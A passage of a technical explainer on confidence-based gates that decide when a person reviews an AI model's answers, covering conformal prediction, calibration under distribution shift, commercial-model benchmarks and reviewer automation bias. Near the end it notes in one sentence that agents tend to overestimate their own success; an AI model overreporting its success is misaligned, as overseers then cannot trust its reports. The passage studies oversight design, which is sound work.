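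Temperature scaling of a single confidence score guarantees only that the answers stay ranked in the same order of confidence. The scores may remain miscalibrated even on the labelled cases used to fit the temperature, because one temperature can't correct both overconfidence at 99% and underconfidence at 80%. Applying the fitted temperature to future cases also assumes that they will resemble the labelled ones.

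#### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction offers a formal guarantee, but it produces a set of possible answers instead of a corrected probability. For example, an operator with 499 labelled multiple-choice questions might want the set to contain the right option 99% of the time.

For each labelled question, the operator computes a score of one minus the probability the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model. The operator sorts the scores from low to high and uses one of them as a cut-off. With $n$ questions and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, its position in the list is

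$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 500 \times 0.99 \rceil = 495$$

If the 495th score is 0.97, the operator keeps every option with a probability of at least 3% on each new question. The system acts alone if only one option is left, and a person decides if there are two or more.

The set will contain the right option at least 99% of the time, however badly calibrated the probabilities are. A poor model produces larger sets, which means more work for the reviewers. The guarantee assumes that the labelled and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. A new model version, a rewritten prompt or users who have learned to steer the model can break this assumption. The 99% is also an average over possible samples of labelled questions. With 499 questions, the true figure for a particular sample could easily be between about 98.2% and 99.6%.

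A more serious limitation for deciding when a person must review is that the guarantee covers all questions together, not specifically those on which the system acts alone. Suppose the sets omit the right option on 10 of 1,000 questions, as the 99% target allows, and the system acts alone on 200. If all 10 misses are among those 200, its error rate when acting alone is 5%, five times the 1% the operator wanted.

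Alves and Vermeersch describe related methods, known as risk control, that choose the threshold directly so that an error rate stays below a set limit. An operator has to check whether that rate is a share of all cases or only of those that pass the threshold. Without such a guarantee, accuracy can fall short of the target. Alves and Vermeersch did not use one, and for one scoring method, a threshold chosen to give 97% accuracy gave only 94.2% on cases they had held back.

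### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

Both kinds of method depend on labelled cases that resemble future ones. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) shows what can happen to a model's confidence when they don't. The researchers trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, then tested them on different topics. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic.

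Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73. On questions near the training data, the predictions followed accuracy. On questions further away, they followed what the researchers call output consistency, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right.

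For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, predictions on arithmetic questions close to its training questions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On new medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Its predictions were far too high on many medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. For models trained on arithmetic, predictions followed accuracy on other arithmetic questions but followed consistency on science and medicine questions.

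These repeated errors are the most important ones for a gate to catch. If a model gives a false answer the same high confidence as a true one, recalibration can't separate them. Suppose local labels show that answers at 99% confidence are right only 93% of the time. The operator could then correct the confidence to 93% and make the gate safe by sending all these answers to a person, but couldn't identify the 7% that are wrong.

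The study only partly refutes the reply. Training worked extremely well when the labels came from very similar questions, and consistency was still a useful guide on new topics. Yax and colleagues also used small models (3 to 9 billion parameters, by their account) that answered without reasoning first. Larger commercial models may behave differently, but outsiders usually can't train them this way or read their internal activity to find out.

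Alves and Vermeersch found similar results when they applied their classifier to six question sets that it had not seen in training. It still ranked answers better than the alternatives, with an AUROC of 0.83. But even with a new threshold chosen on those same answers, it could let through only 20.7% of them at 95% accuracy, a third of its earlier share. Part of the drop occurred because the model itself was less accurate, answering 65% of the new questions correctly compared with 81% before.

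For closed models, Alves and Vermeersch propose classifiers that read only the question, any supporting text and the answer. On familiar question sets, these classifiers let 9.0% to 22.7% of answers through without review at 95% accuracy. On the new sets, none let through more than 0.4%. A model that makes fewer errors might do better, but these figures give an operator little reason to expect a text-only classifier to work on a new task.

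#### Errors that nobody sees

The operator needs the right answers to past cases to maintain the rule for when a person must review, but as Saketos and colleagues point out, the operator learns them only when an expert reviews a case. If an early estimate of the system's accuracy at some confidence level is too high, the system acts alone on cases at that level, and the operator gets no further reviews with which to correct the estimate.

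They deal with this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy at each confidence level, which sends more cases to experts until there is enough evidence. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also review a fraction of the high-confidence answers. If 1,000 answers a week exceed the confidence threshold and people check 50 at random, they should find about one error every two weeks at 99% accuracy, but three or four a week at 93%, so a few weeks of checks would reveal the lower accuracy.

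### Tests with commercial models

The most detailed test of this method on recent commercial models comes from Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the systems had to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence.

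The researchers used half the cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test it. They aimed for at least 76% of cases to be right after any review, with 95% statistical confidence, and assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. The table shows eight of the systems. The "accuracy alone" and AUROC columns come from the first half of the cases, and the last two columns come from the second.

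| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Sent to review | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 83.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% |
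| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% |

The amount of human review a model needs depends partly on its discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, and partly on the thresholds available. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its discrimination was worse. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best discrimination of all 16 systems but needed nearly twice as much review as the equally accurate MiniMax-M3. None of Qwen's available thresholds came close to the target, and the one used sent far more cases to review than necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that worked sent every case to a person.

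GLM-5.2 narrowly reached 76% on the test cases but failed the statistical requirement. Chatrath and colleagues had chosen thresholds that beat the target by five points on the first half of the cases. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of thresholds chosen this way passed on the second half, compared with 46% of those chosen only to meet the target.

The confidence scores were useful, but not nearly good enough for a 99% threshold. Based on the table, verdicts confident enough to skip review were wrong about one time in six for GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Assuming reviewers make no mistakes, skipping review of those verdicts would be worthwhile only if an error cost less than about six reviews.

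#### Cancer records and local evidence

A second test, from the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, compared stated confidence with evidence from local reviewers. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini read the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decide whether each change of drugs began a new line of treatment. Clinicians had already determined the right answers, so the researchers could simulate different ways of choosing patients for review.

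The goal was to leave no more than 5% of patients with an unreviewed error. Choosing patients at random meant reviewing 81.9% of them, and choosing those with the lowest stated confidence meant reviewing 62.2%. Oni and colleagues got this down to 44.6% by ignoring the model's confidence and counting how often clinicians had overturned similar decisions. They estimate the chance that a decision is wrong as

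$$\hat{p} = \frac{e + 4\pi}{n + 4}$$

Here $n$ is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have reviewed, $e$ is the number they overturned, and $\pi$ is a starting estimate based on how clinicians usually treat that kind of change. If the starting estimate is 20% and clinicians have overturned 3 of 6 similar decisions, the new estimate is 3.8 / 10, or 38%.

The method worked because the errors clustered. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 8.7% of the decisions but 34% of the errors. This supports using local labels, but it also suggests that an operator with enough of them may have little need for the model's own confidence.

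#### No published field study found

Both tests replayed cases with known answers. *Pinocchio* (2026) works through similar rules for when a person must review answers from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, but its finance example assumes that a junior analyst is right 75% of the time and that a senior review costs $50. A limited search found no field study of a confidence-based review rule on a commercial model. Companies may use such rules without publishing the results.

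Some studies of models in real clinical work provide related evidence but don't test a rule for deciding which answers a person must review. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), a model filled in 4,214 items for clinical registries at several sites. It declined to answer 1% of them, while 9% of all items didn't match the answer human experts had agreed on. If the operator had sent only the declined items to human reviewers, the reviewers would have seen 43 items and missed nearly 400 mismatches.

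### How people read a model's confidence

The value of sending cases to a person depends on that person's judgment, which the model can also influence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's token probabilities.

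People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of about 0.59, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer who reads a fluent justification may therefore approve an answer that the confidence gate rightly flagged.

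Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin some explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", then selected the ratings people gave when the phrase matched the model's confidence, as measured by token probability. In those ratings, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

But it did not make people better at answering the questions themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects. Sending cases to such reviewers would add cost without removing errors, even if the confidence threshold selected the cases perfectly.

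A model can influence even expert reviewers. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports that a system flagged all 206 patients whose prescriptions a clinician judged to need attention. The clinician saw the system's output while reviewing each case, which probably made the two agree more often. To measure how accurate reviewers are, an operator should have some of them decide before they see the model's answer.

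Telling clinicians that a model has declined to answer can lead them to miss diagnoses. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians with a diagnostic model that was not a language model. Withholding the model's potentially harmful predictions reduced the harm from clinicians following bad advice, but it increased the number of conditions they missed. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), citing what appears to be the same experiment, reports that clinicians who were told the model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians who had no model. Perhaps some took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. RadLE's handover index rewards a model for passing uncertain cases to a specialist, but a handover helps the patient only if the specialist then gets the case right.

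### Visible errors and rare ones

A confidence threshold for human review is easiest to justify when errors are common, do little harm and are soon noticed. If a model puts a support ticket in the wrong category, an employee will usually notice and move it. A company that handles thousands of tickets a week can collect enough labels in days to measure how often answers at each confidence level are right, and can adjust the threshold when the model or the customers change. A poorly chosen first threshold causes some extra work. Even poorly calibrated confidence scores may save money here if they separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well.

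A confidence threshold is hard to set and test when the errors it guards against are rare and costly. Suppose an agent can delete files without asking, and a wrong deletion costs as much as 10,000 reviews. The agent should then skip review only when its confidence is at least 99.99%. A model that gives confidence in whole percentages can't express that figure, and testing the threshold would take about 30,000 labelled cases without an error. A wrong deletion may also go unnoticed until someone needs the file, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the threshold works.

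Such a gate is even riskier with agents because they tend to overestimate their own success. *READY or Not* lets an operator limit severe losses as well as the average error rate, but its clinical test used only an average target. An operator with no reliable evidence of how accurate the model is when its confidence is high can require approval for every irreversible action, whatever the model's confidence, and use low confidence only to add reviews elsewhere. If the confidence is wrong, the result is an unnecessary review or a missed optional one, and the agent still can't delete files without permission.
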